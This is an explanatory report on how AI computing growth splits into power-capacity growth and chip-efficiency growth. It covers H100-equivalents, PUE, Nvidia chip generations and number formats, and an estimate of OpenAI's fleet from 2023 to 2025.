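# Separating chip efficiency from power capacity in estimates of AI computing growth

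## How power and computing capacity are measured

OpenAI roughly tripled the power capacity of its data centers in 2024 and again in 2025. Over those two years, its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year by outside estimates. Computing capacity here means the total operations per second that all its chips can perform at their rated peak.

AI developers train and run their models on specialized chips, and large sites hold hundreds of thousands of them. Companies and journalists often describe the size of a site, or of a company's whole fleet, by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). Outsiders can estimate power fairly well from evidence like that listed in *Methodology*, which the research group Epoch AI published for its database of data centers. The list includes satellite images of cooling equipment, permits for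 backup generators, and company statements. The type and number of chips are usually harder to learn, so people use power as a proxy for computing capacity and sometimes call it compute. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote that "Compute grew 3X year over year" and gave the yearly figures in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the same gigawatts into computing capacity, which gives the fourfold estimate. The two growth rates describe the same fleet but differ because newer chips do more computation per watt.

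### Multiplying growth factors and splitting them

One identity connects the two quantities:

computing capacity = power capacity × hardware efficiency

Hardware efficiency is computing capacity per megawatt (MW). Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where 1 H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so hardware efficiency is measured in H100e per MW. For example, a 100 MW fleet with an efficiency of 600 H100e per MW has a computing capacity of 60,000 H100e.

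Computing capacity is the product of power and efficiency, so their growth factors multiply. If power triples in a year and efficiency rises by a third, computing capacity grows by a factor of 3 × 4/3 = 4. Adding the percentage increases (200% plus 33%) gives 233%, or a factor of only 3.33. The difference of 0.67 is the efficiency gain on the power that the developer added during the year.

Dividing the growth in computing capacity by the growth in power capacity gives an efficiency gain of 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33, or about 33% a year. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the inputs. If computing capacity actually grew by a factor of 3.6 or 4.4 instead of 4, an error of 10% either way, the implied efficiency gain would range from 20% to 47% a year.

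How much of the fourfold growth belongs to power? Ordinary subtraction gives an answer that depends on the order of the steps. Start from 100 units of computing capacity. Triple the power first and capacity rises by 200, after which better chips add another 100, so power gets two thirds of the credit. Improve the chips first and capacity rises by 33, after which tripling the power adds 267, and power gets 89%. Logarithms remove the ambiguity, because they turn a product into a sum:

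log 4 = log 3 + log 1.33

Power accounts for log 3 ÷ log 4, or 79%, of the growth, and efficiency for the remaining 21%. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, of which power supplies 1.58 and efficiency 0.42. These shares only divide up the growth that occurred. We can't infer from them what OpenAI would have built without better chips, since it might have rented more power or less.

The same growth rate can be written in several ways. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the growth in the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter as 2.5× a year, as a doubling every 9 months, and as 0.40 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Dividing the doubling time of computing capacity by that of power gives power's share of the growth in logarithmic terms. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled every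 ten months since 2024, and Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity was doubling every seven months. Power therefore accounts for 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, of the growth. The implied efficiency gain is about 43% a year, but this is a rough estimate because the site with the most power may not be the site with the most computing capacity.

### Which watts

A watt measures power, the rate at which energy is produced or used, while a watt-hour measures an amount of energy. In *How much electricity does a power plant generate?*, the US Energy Information Administration gives the example of a 100 MW generator that produces 2,400 megawatt-hours by running at full capacity for 24 hours. Epoch AI puts data centers' average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, so a 100 MW site at 70% would use 1,680 megawatt-hours a day. Confusion between the two units explains why some reported figures on AI seem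 inconsistent. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 watt-hours as the energy for a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message, and tens of gigawatts as the rate at which all AI computing worldwide uses electricity.

A power figure can also be ambiguous about which equipment on the site it covers. IT power is what the servers, storage and networking can draw. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in converting electricity. Epoch AI breaks down power by layer for a data center at full load, mostly using Nvidia's specifications for one system, the GB200. The following figures apply its multipliers to a chip rated at 1,000 watts.

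| Layer | Multiplier on the layer above | Watts per 1,000-watt chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | – | 1,000 |
| Server, with its other processors and internal links | 1.53 | 1,530 |
| All IT equipment, with switches between servers | 1.14 | 1,744 |
| Whole facility | 1.40 | 2,442 |

The chips thus account for only about 41% of facility power, so dividing a site's total power by the wattage on a chip's data sheet overestimates the number of chips by a factor of more than two.

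The last multiplier in the table is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a measure introduced by the industry group The Green Grid in 2007. It is facility power divided by IT power, so a site that used all its power for IT equipment would score 1.0. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 across the data centers of all kinds it surveyed, and new sites routinely reach 1.3 or better where design and climate allow. Those are annual averages, but the relevant ratio for sizing a site is the one at full load, which Epoch AI calls peak PUE. Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be slightly higher because hot days need more cooling, and uses defaults of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Across the 96 sites in its database, it counts 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

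A gigawatt figure that isn't labeled as IT or facility power could therefore be off by 30% as a measure of IT power. OpenAI doesn't label its gigawatt figures, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats them as most likely IT power. Growth rates are less affected. If a company uses the same definition every year and its PUE holds steady, the PUE cancels out and the growth factor is right under either definition. If the definition changes partway through the series, the growth factor is wrong. For example, a fleet that goes from 100 MW of IT power to 300 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.3 appears to have tripled, but its IT power has reached only 231 MW, a growth factor of 2.3.

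### Rated operations and the H100-equivalent

Computing capacity is also a rating. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak operations per second on each chip's data sheet, using 8-bit numbers (the number format is how many bits a chip spends on each number, and fewer bits allow more operations). Nvidia's data sheets need one correction. They normally quote speeds "with sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some of the arithmetic and that most workloads don't use, so Epoch AI halves them. For the H100 this brings 3,958 trillion operations a second down to 1,979 trillion, and that number defines the unit:

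H100e = rated 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7 chip, which can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s amount to 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent (H100e) an imperfect proxy for real performance. Actual workloads achieve only part of a chip's rated peak, a share known as utilization. If utilization differs between old and new chips, growth in H100e will misstate growth in useful work. Power figures are also ratings. Chip makers publish a thermal design power, which Epoch AI treats as the maximum draw and distinguishes from actual consumption. Hardware efficiency in H100e per MW is therefore one rating divided by another. It is useful for comparing the rated efficiency of chip fleets, but it doesn't measure how heavily they are used.

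Even so, it separates sites that megawatts alone would rank wrongly. In Epoch AI's database the largest site by IT power is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e. The Memphis site has 9% less power and 36% more computing capacity, because it gets about 1,175 H100e from each megawatt where New Carlisle, which Amazon has filled with its own Trainium chips, gets about 790. (Epoch AI's trends dashboard has Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e, which may include a later stage of construction.)

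### Why a fleet lags behind its newest chips

A fleet's stock is everything in use at a given date, and its additions are what the owner installed during a year. A new chip improves the efficiency of the additions at once, but because older chips stay in use, it improves the efficiency of the stock only in proportion to its share of the stock's power.

Take the 100 MW fleet from before, at 600 H100e per MW. Its owner adds 200 MW of new chips that achieve 900 H100e per MW, half as much again as the old ones. The additions bring 180,000 H100e, the total reaches 240,000, and the average over 300 MW is 800 H100e per MW. Power has tripled and computing capacity has quadrupled, the same pattern as OpenAI's, and chips that are 50% better have lifted the fleet average by 33%. In general, with no retirements,

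growth in fleet efficiency = s + (1 − s) × r

where s is the old chips' share of year-end power and r is the efficiency of the additions relative to the old average. Here s is one third and r is 1.5. A fleet whose power grew by only 25% would have s = 0.8, and the same new chips would raise its average by just 10%. Fast-growing fleets track the newest hardware closely; slow ones don't.

The lag also continues into the following year. If the owner then adds another 600 MW of the same chips, the average rises from 800 to 867 H100e per MW without any technical progress, because the old chips make up a smaller share of the fleet. An efficiency gain in a fleet's figures can therefore reflect a chip that came out a year or two earlier.

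Older buildings also dilute improvements in average PUE. New sites reach 1.3, but the survey average hardly moves, partly because old facilities stay open. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 27% of respondents work in data centers more than 15 years old. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports that weighting facilities by size lowers the average from 1.52 to 1.36. Averages for a chip fleet should be weighted by megawatts, because a plain average over chip models would count a handful of old servers as much as a new campus.

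Stock and additions also grow at different rates, and sources quote both. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Suppose additions of 200 triple a stock of 100 in one year. If additions then grow 2.7-fold, to 540, the stock grows from 300 to 840, a factor of 2.8. The two rates converge if additions keep growing at a constant rate, but in any single year the growth rate of sales should not be used as the growth rate of the stock. Sales figures also include chips that are not yet working, because of the deployment lag between a chip's recorded sale and its first use in a data center.

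### Two meanings of "effective compute"

"Effective compute" has two meanings. The narrow one is power capacity adjusted for better chips, which is the same as computing capacity (3 × 1.33 = 4). The wider one, common in research on how models improve, also includes software efficiency, meaning progress in algorithms and data that gets the same result from fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the formula as compute efficiency gain × training compute. In this wider sense, a method that halves the operations needed to train a given model doubles effective compute without any new chips. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* avoids confusion by using separate terms, "physical FLOP" and "effective FLOP" (a FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step).

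The choice of sense changes the numbers greatly. The best guess in Epoch AI's article is that software efficiency in training improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. If a developer's training compute also grew fourfold in a year, its effective compute in the wide sense would grow between 8-fold and 200-fold over that interval, and nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about software efficiency.

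Mixing the senses of "effective compute" counts progress twice. If power triples, chip efficiency improves by a third and software efficiency doubles, effective compute in the wide sense grows by a factor of 3 × 4/3 × 2 = 8. Someone who mistakes the 8 for hardware growth and then adjusts for better software will multiply by 2 again and get 16. Someone who mistakes it for growth in power and adjusts for better chips will multiply by 4/3 again and get about 10.7.

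Utilization can also be counted twice in a less obvious way. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, an essay from around early 2024, describes two valid ways to split effective compute. One uses the operations a training run performed and the operations needed to reach a given result. The other uses chip-hours, adjusted for chip speed, and the chip-hours needed to reach that result. For example, a developer might use the same chips for the same time, raise utilization from 30% to 40%, and halve the operations needed through better algorithms. In the first split, operations performed rise by a factor of 1.33 and operations needed fall by a factor of 2, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2.67. In the second, chip-hours stay constant and chip-hours needed fall by a factor of 2.67, which gives the same result. Combining the growth in operations from the first split with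 the fall in chip-hours needed from the second gives 3.56, which counts the utilization gain twice.

The essay estimates, with wide error bars, that a developer at the time of writing could match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with about 170 times fewer operations and about 414 times less hardware. The ratio between these two figures, roughly 2.4, reflects better utilization and shorter number formats. The essay calls this ratio "hardware efficiency", but it is a different quantity from H100e per MW.

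## What one chip generation adds per watt

A fleet's efficiency depends on its chips, which for most AI companies come mainly from Nvidia. Replacing Nvidia's H100 with its successor, the GB200, raises computing capacity per megawatt of IT power by a factor of about 1.76, or roughly 30% a year. The yearly rate depends on the dates used, and both figures change with the number format.

### From server watts to H100e per MW

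Epoch AI first divides the rated power of each chip's most common server by the number of GPUs inside (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes). ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives 10,200 W as the maximum draw of a server built around the H200, an H100 with more memory. The server holds eight GPUs, so each accounts for 1,275 W. The GB200 goes into 72-GPU racks that Nvidia sells as the NVL72, and Epoch AI's figure of 1,833 W per GPU corresponds to 132 kW per rack. Switches and other IT equipment outside the servers add another 14%.

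H100: 1,275 W × 1.14 = 1,454 W per GPU, and 1,000,000 ÷ 1,454 × 1.00 H100e = 688 H100e per MW

GB200: 1,833 W × 1.14 = 2,090 W per GPU, and 1,000,000 ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 H100e = 1,210 H100e per MW

The table applies the same steps to two more chips, the older A100 and the GB300, an update of the GB200. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives the dates of first shipment.

| Chip | First shipped | Server watts per GPU | IT watts per GPU | H100e per GPU | H100e per MW |
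|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | 812.5 | 926 | 0.315 | 340 |
| H100 | October 2022 | 1,275 | 1,454 | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 | Late 2024 | 1,833 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| GB300 | Mid-2025 | 1,944 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 1,140 |

The H100 is twice as efficient as the A100, and the GB200 is 76% more efficient than the H100. The GB300 is about 6% less efficient than the GB200 by this measure, because it draws more power and has the same 8-bit rating. Its advantages are in memory and 4-bit arithmetic, which H100e doesn't measure.

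The overhead of 1.14 is the least certain input. Epoch AI applies this GB200 figure to every chip, but its model of OpenAI's fleet allows a range of 1.00 to 1.35. The H100 provides 784 H100e per MW at an overhead of 1.00 and 581 at 1.35. If both chips have the same overhead, it cancels out and the gain stays at 1.76. But the H100's overhead may be higher, because an NVL72 rack already contains the switches that link its 72 GPUs, while eight-GPU servers need outside equipment to connect to one another. ChinaTalk adds this equipment separately for the H200. With an overhead of 1.25 for the H100 and 1.14 for the GB200, the gain would be 1.93.

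GPUs are also easy to miscount. Strictly, "GB200" refers to a module with two GPUs, though in the table it means one GPU. Each GPU consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. He was counting dies, as You and colleagues explain, so the company had shipped 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. Multiplying 6 million by 2.53 H100e would give twice the true computing capacity.

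### More power per chip, less per operation

A GB200 performs 2.53 times as many operations per second as an H100 and needs 1.44 times as much power, including each chip's share of the server. It therefore performs 1.76 times as many operations per second per watt (2.53 ÷ 1.44).

A company with 100 MW of IT power to fill can install about 68,800 H100s or 47,900 GB200s. The GB200s would provide 121,000 H100e instead of 68,800, with 30% fewer chips. Reaching 100,000 H100e would take 145 MW with H100s and 83 MW with GB200s. But replacing each H100 with a GB200 would raise the company's power needs by 44%.

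Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015 and performance per watt about 1.4-fold. Together, these rates imply that the power draw of a leading chip grew by about 14% a year.

### Where the gain comes from

Part of the 1.76-fold gain comes from the server around the chip. The H100 is rated at 700 W, and Epoch AI puts the power of a whole H100 server at 1.82 times that of its GPUs. For the GB200 the ratio is only 1.53, which implies about 1,200 W for the GPU alone. Per watt of chip power, the gain is therefore 2.53 ÷ (1,200 ÷ 700), or 1.47. The rest of the server also uses a smaller share of the power, which contributes a factor of 1.82 ÷ 1.53, or 1.19. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.76. A comparison based on the chips' power ratings would miss the server factor, which is about 30% of the gain in logarithmic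 terms.

More silicon per package explains most of the GB200's extra speed but not its higher efficiency. An H100 has one die and a GB200 has two, and each GB200 die performs only about 1.26 times as many operations as an H100. Adding a second identical die at the same speed would double both operations and chip power, leaving operations per chip watt unchanged. Extra silicon can improve efficiency indirectly, because designers can run it at a lower clock speed and voltage, which reduces the energy per operation.

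Smaller transistors also reduce the energy per operation. They contributed to the efficiency gain from A100 to H100, when Nvidia moved from a 7-nanometer manufacturing process to a 4-nanometer one. Blackwell chips use a refined version of that 4-nanometer process, so their 1.47-fold gain must come mostly from design changes. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nanometers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

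Over a longer period, the largest gains came from specialized matrix units and shorter number formats. Most of the computation in AI models is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, handles a block of these multiplications with one instruction, so the chip fetches fewer instructions and moves less data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the H100's matrix units are about 7 times as fast as its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic when they use a 19-bit format, about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and about 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. So the matrix units account for roughly a factor of 7, and each later shortening of the format for another factor of 2.

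These two sources can't explain the 76% gain from H100 to GB200, since both chips have matrix units and both ratings are for 8-bit numbers. They matter in comparisons that start with much older chips or switch number formats between chips.

### Turning the gain into a yearly rate

The annual growth rate is the gain of 1.76 raised to the power of one over the number of years between the two chips, minus one. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024, which gives a rate of 33% a year. First shipments were about 2.2 years apart, which gives 29% a year.

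Volume sales are a better guide to what companies could install. According to You et al., H100 revenue was well above A100 revenue by January 2023, and Blackwell reached nearly 70% of Nvidia's data center computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025. That interval of 2.25 years again gives a rate of 29% a year. Volume use came later still. Epoch AI notes that overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025. If these delays stretched the interval to 2.75 years, the rate would be 23% a year.

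The estimate also depends on which chips are compared. The GB300 made up about two thirds of Blackwell sales by late 2025. Efficiency rose by 66% from the H100 to the GB300, which first shipped about 2.75 years apart, or 20% a year. From the A100 to the GB200, it rose by a factor of 3.55 over about 4.5 years, or 33% a year. The longer span is less sensitive to an error of a few months in either date, but it includes the larger step from the A100 to the H100. For the transition from Hopper (the generation of the H100 and H200) to Blackwell alone, a range of 20–33% a year is reasonable.

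### The comparison in other number formats

As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, with some loss of precision. The H100 is rated at about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit, and the GB200 at 2,500 trillion and 5,000 trillion. Speed rises by about the same factor in both formats, so the efficiency gain is 1.76 in either one.

In 4-bit, the GB200's gain per megawatt over the H100 doubles to a factor of about 3.5. The GB200 performs 10,000 trillion operations a second in this format, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode and has to process such numbers at its 8-bit speed. The GB300's gain is about 5.0 because its 4-bit rating is higher, at about 15,000 trillion. These gains combine better hardware with a format that the older chip doesn't support, and they apply only to work that a developer can do in 4-bit without losing too much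 accuracy.

The A100 poses a similar problem at 8-bit precision because it supports 8-bit integers but not 8-bit floating-point numbers, which have an exponent and so cover a much wider range of values. Epoch AI uses either kind for its 8-bit ratings. In the data that You and colleagues describe, 147,645 A100s count as 46,554 H100e, or 0.315 each, which matches the A100's rating of 624 trillion integer operations a second.

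That score is reasonable for running models, where integers often suffice. For training, it overstates the A100's performance, because developers generally trained on it in 16-bit, at half the speed. Measured by its 16-bit speed, an A100 would count as 0.158 H100e, and a megawatt of A100s as 170 H100e instead of 340. A developer who moved from 16-bit training on A100s to 8-bit training on H100s would then get 4.0 times as much computing per megawatt, twice what the table implies. The table's figure of 2.0 holds if the format stays the same.

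Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examines 837 notable models released since 2008 and identifies the training format for 272 of them, using a language model to read technical reports and code. Two 16-bit formats each reached half of new models around their third year and became the default within five. If 8-bit floating point follows the same path, it will be the standard around 2028. The automated method was wrong in 8 of 194 hand-labeled cases. A more serious weakness is that the developers of many prominent recent models publish few technical details. Because large models have tended to use new formats early, the count probably lags behind adoption at the leading companies.

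Epoch AI elsewhere assumes that most of the largest training runs already use 8-bit floating point, and that 4-bit integers are more likely to be used for running models. Uptime Institute describes 4-bit as typical for both training and running models. For training, Epoch AI's assumption seems safer because, according to its adoption study, keeping training stable in 4-bit remains difficult.

Because H100e compares chips at 8-bit, a change of number format doesn't count as a hardware improvement. If a developer trains in 16-bit on H100s and then in 8-bit on GB200s, its rated speed per megawatt rises by a factor of 3.5, but its H100e per megawatt rises by a factor of only 1.76. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the switch to 8-bit, which was already available on the H100.

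### Rubin and the newest chips from Google and Amazon

Nvidia began shipping Rubin in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that the company expected Vera Rubin systems to supply 20% of its data center revenue that quarter. Without sparsity, Nvidia rates one Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit, 17,500 trillion in 8-bit and 35,000 trillion in 4-bit. By the 8-bit rating, one Rubin GPU is equivalent to 8.84 H100s.

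Some published comparisons overstate the improvement. Nvidia also lists 50,000 trillion operations a second for 4-bit inference (running a trained model), but that rating assumes sparsity. Tom's Hardware reports it as 5 times the GB200's rating, and the 35,000 trillion for training as 3.5 times. Both ratios imply a GB200 baseline of 10,000 trillion, which is its rating without sparsity. The like-for-like gain per GPU is therefore 3.5 times over the GB200 and about 2.3 times over the GB300.

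Nvidia says a 72-GPU Rubin rack draws 227 kW in its highest-power mode, or 3,153 W per GPU. Multiplying by Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.14 gives 3,594 W of IT power per GPU. At 8.84 H100e per GPU, Rubin provides about 2,460 H100e per MW, twice the GB200's figure and 3.6 times the H100's. The next table shows how much the gain depends on the format.

| Trillion operations a second per watt of IT power | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ GB200 |
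|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.68 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| 8-bit | 1.36 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 4.87 | 2.03 |
| 4-bit | 1.36 | 4.79 | 6.77 | 9.74 | 2.03 |

In 16-bit, Rubin is slightly less efficient than the Blackwell-based GB200 at rated power. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, whereas earlier chips were twice as fast, so Nvidia evidently devoted the new chip's extra silicon and power to shorter number formats. In the about 3.9 years between the first shipments of the H100 and Rubin, efficiency grew by 39% a year in 8-bit and 13% a year in 16-bit.

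Chips should be compared in the same number format, and it has to be one that developers use. Uptime Institute recommends that operators compare AI servers by their 32-bit ratings, for consistency. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Rubin is rated at 130 trillion operations a second and the H100 at about 66 trillion, but Rubin would appear about 20% less efficient per watt than the H100, a chip four years older.

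Nvidia's own figures for a large site imply more than 2,460 H100e per MW. The company says that 100 MW can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs under a power-management system called MaxLPS, which would give 3,540 H100e per MW even with cooling included. But 40,000 GPUs fill about 556 racks, which could draw 126 MW at 227 kW each. The GPUs can't all run at maximum power at once, so counting each at its full rating overstates what the site could sustain in its most power-intensive work. Nvidia describes its one-megawatt example of the same arrangement (400 GPUs, at a PUE of 1.1) as illustrative and says that testing of Rubin is still in progress. The 2,460 figure is more comparable with those for the other chips, because all of them divide peak operations by peak power.

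Rubin's ratings also changed before it shipped. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gave 1.8 kW per GPU and about 16,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its later article, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, put the power at 2.3 kW. That is 28% more power, while Nvidia's current 8-bit rating is only 9% above the earlier figure, so operations per chip watt fell by about 14%. Efficiency estimates made from early specifications can therefore be noticeably too high. The ratings can also understate measured gains, by an even larger margin. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on tasks for AI agents, whereas the 8-bit ratings imply 2.2 times.

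There is less evidence on other companies' chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, totaling 2 million H100e of computing capacity. The average of about 2.5 H100e per chip is close to the GB200's and a little above the TPUv7's 2.3, though rounding could explain the difference. This average is little evidence of the chips' efficiency without their power draw. For older hardware, Epoch AI estimates about 1,009 H100e per MW for Google's fleet of TPUs from the fifth generation on, and 754 for Amazon's Trainium2. It had to estimate the Trainium2's power draw because Amazon hasn't published specifications. Amazon launched a successor, Trainium3, in December 2025.

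### The 40%-a-year trend

Many estimates of chip efficiency use a growth rate of 40% a year, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). That rate covers leading chips up to October 2024, before Blackwell was in wide use. Efficiency here means 16-bit operations per second per watt of chip power alone. The most efficient chips on record at the time were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion, and the H100, at up to 1.4 trillion.

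Nvidia's later chips have fallen well short of that rate on the same measure. The GB200 reaches about 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip watt, which is no better than the MTIA and amounts to an improvement of about 20% a year on the H100. Rubin, at 2.3 kW, reaches about 1.7 trillion. If Nvidia had kept up 40% a year from the H100's first shipments, Rubin would reach more than 5 trillion.

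Rubin's 8-bit efficiency gain is about 29% a year when only the chip's power is counted. Including server and network power raises it to 39%, which matches the earlier trend partly by coincidence, because the two rates are measured differently.

Epoch AI repeated the 40% figure in its November 2026 overview of AI chips and added that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. The two numbers don't agree, because doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. The overview's example supports the lower rate. Nvidia's B200, the standalone version of the GB200's GPU, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from four years earlier, which works out to 32% a year.

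An older trend excludes matrix units and short formats. In its 2023 study of machine learning hardware, Epoch AI found that efficiency in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 3.0 years (interval 2.7 to 3.3 years), or about 26% growth a year. The difference between 26% and 40% roughly indicates how much the specialized units and shorter formats added, though the two estimates cover different sets of chips.

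Shorter number formats can't supply that extra growth for much longer. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. A company that now trains in 8-bit could gain another factor of 2 by learning to train in 4-bit. After that, further efficiency gains would have to come from better transistors, chip designs and servers.

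## OpenAI's computing fleet from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's fleet contains three generations of Nvidia chips, so its efficiency depends on each generation's share of the power. Epoch AI estimates that over two years the fleet's power capacity grew 9.5-fold and its computing capacity grew about 17-fold, or roughly fourfold a year on average. Plausible errors in the inputs change that average fairly little, but the growth in each single year is much less certain.

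### OpenAI's power figures

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power. Friar gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. OpenAI's chart labels these as year-end values and marks the 2025 figure as an estimate. Power capacity grew by a factor of 3.0 in 2024 and 3.2 in 2025, or 3.1 a year on average.

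OpenAI had reasons to present these figures favorably. Friar used them to argue that revenue follows computing capacity. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI repeated them in a later memo as evidence of its lead over Anthropic. The repetition suggests that OpenAI had found no large error in its 2025 estimate, but it doesn't independently confirm the figures.

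The figures are also imprecise. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart and found that their heights matched the rounded labels, so the bars are no more precise than the labels.

### From megawatts to H100e

Epoch AI treats the fleet as a stack of yearly additions. It assumes that OpenAI keeps its chips for several years, because the company reportedly rents them on long-term contracts (the research firm SemiAnalysis calls five years typical). It also assumes that nearly all the chips are Nvidia's. OpenAI has made deals for chips from AMD, Amazon and Broadcom, but Epoch AI thinks none of these reached significant scale in 2025. The conversion then takes four steps:

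1. Subtract each year-end power figure from the next to get the power added: 400 MW in 2024 and 1,300 MW in 2025.
2. Split the added power among chip types according to Nvidia's sales mix, using sales from about one quarter earlier to allow for the deployment lag.
3. Divide each chip type's power by its IT watts per chip to get the number of chips.
4. Multiply each number by the chip's H100e rating and add up the results for all years.

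Step 2 splits the chips by power, not by number. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 W each and a million A100s that need 1,000 W each. The H100s are half the chips but account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, Epoch AI would infer 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s, or 40,000 of each.

For 2025, a split of two thirds Blackwell and one third Hopper comes close to Epoch AI's result, if all the Blackwell chips are GB200s:

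Blackwell: 867 MW ÷ 2,090 W = 415,000 GPUs, and 415,000 × 2.53 = 1,049,000 H100e

Hopper: 433 MW ÷ 1,454 W = 298,000 GPUs, and 298,000 × 1.00 = 298,000 H100e

These additions provide 1.35 million H100e. With the 384,000 H100e that OpenAI already had, the total is 1.73 million, compared with Epoch AI's 1.74 million. The two-thirds share is a reconstruction, but it fits Epoch AI's ratio of about 1.5 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell GPU in the whole fleet at the end of 2025.

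Nvidia's annual report is a weak check on the size of OpenAI's fleet. In it, Nvidia says an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this company to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about 13% of the total.

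### The efficiency of the fleet and of its additions

Dividing Epoch AI's estimates by OpenAI's power figures gives the efficiency of the fleet at each year-end. Dividing each year's increase in the estimates by that year's increase in power gives the efficiency of the year's additions.

| Year-end | Power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | Fleet average (H100e per MW) | That year's additions (H100e per MW) |
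|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 | 103,000 | 515 | – |
| 2024 | 600 | 384,000 | 640 | 703 |
| 2025 | 1,900 | 1,740,000 | 916 | 1,043 |

In 2023, OpenAI's fleet averaged about halfway between the A100's 340 H100e per MW and the H100's 688, so each chip accounted for roughly half of the fleet's power. Nearly all the chips OpenAI added in 2024 were Hopper chips. Its 2025 additions averaged about 1,040 H100e per MW, between the H100's 688 and the GB200's 1,210.

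These efficiencies are slightly too high because Epoch AI adjusts OpenAI's power figures upward by about 3% on balance before converting them, while the table divides by the unadjusted figures. This is why the 2024 additions appear more efficient than the H100, although hardly any Blackwell chips were in use yet. With Epoch AI's adjusted 1,950 MW for the end of 2025, the fleet average is 892 H100e per MW instead of 916.

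Fleet efficiency rose by 24% in 2024 and 43% in 2025, an average of 33% a year. The 2025 gain exceeded the 20–33% annual improvement from Hopper to Blackwell, even though OpenAI kept its old chips, because new generations arrive in steps and OpenAI got most of Blackwell's 76% advantage within a single year. It also added so much power capacity that the new chips soon made up most of the fleet. In logarithmic terms, power capacity accounted for 83% of the growth in computing in 2024 and 76% in 2025, and efficiency accounted for the rest.

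### How uncertain each input is

Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of values, draws at random from every range many times, and repeats the calculation for each draw. Its estimate is the median result, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For the end of 2025, that interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that setting the ranges involves some guesswork.

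OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each figure could be off by up to 50 MW either way. An error of that size would be a quarter of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the 1,900 MW figure. Epoch AI treats small errors as more likely than large ones and assumes that errors in different years are unrelated.

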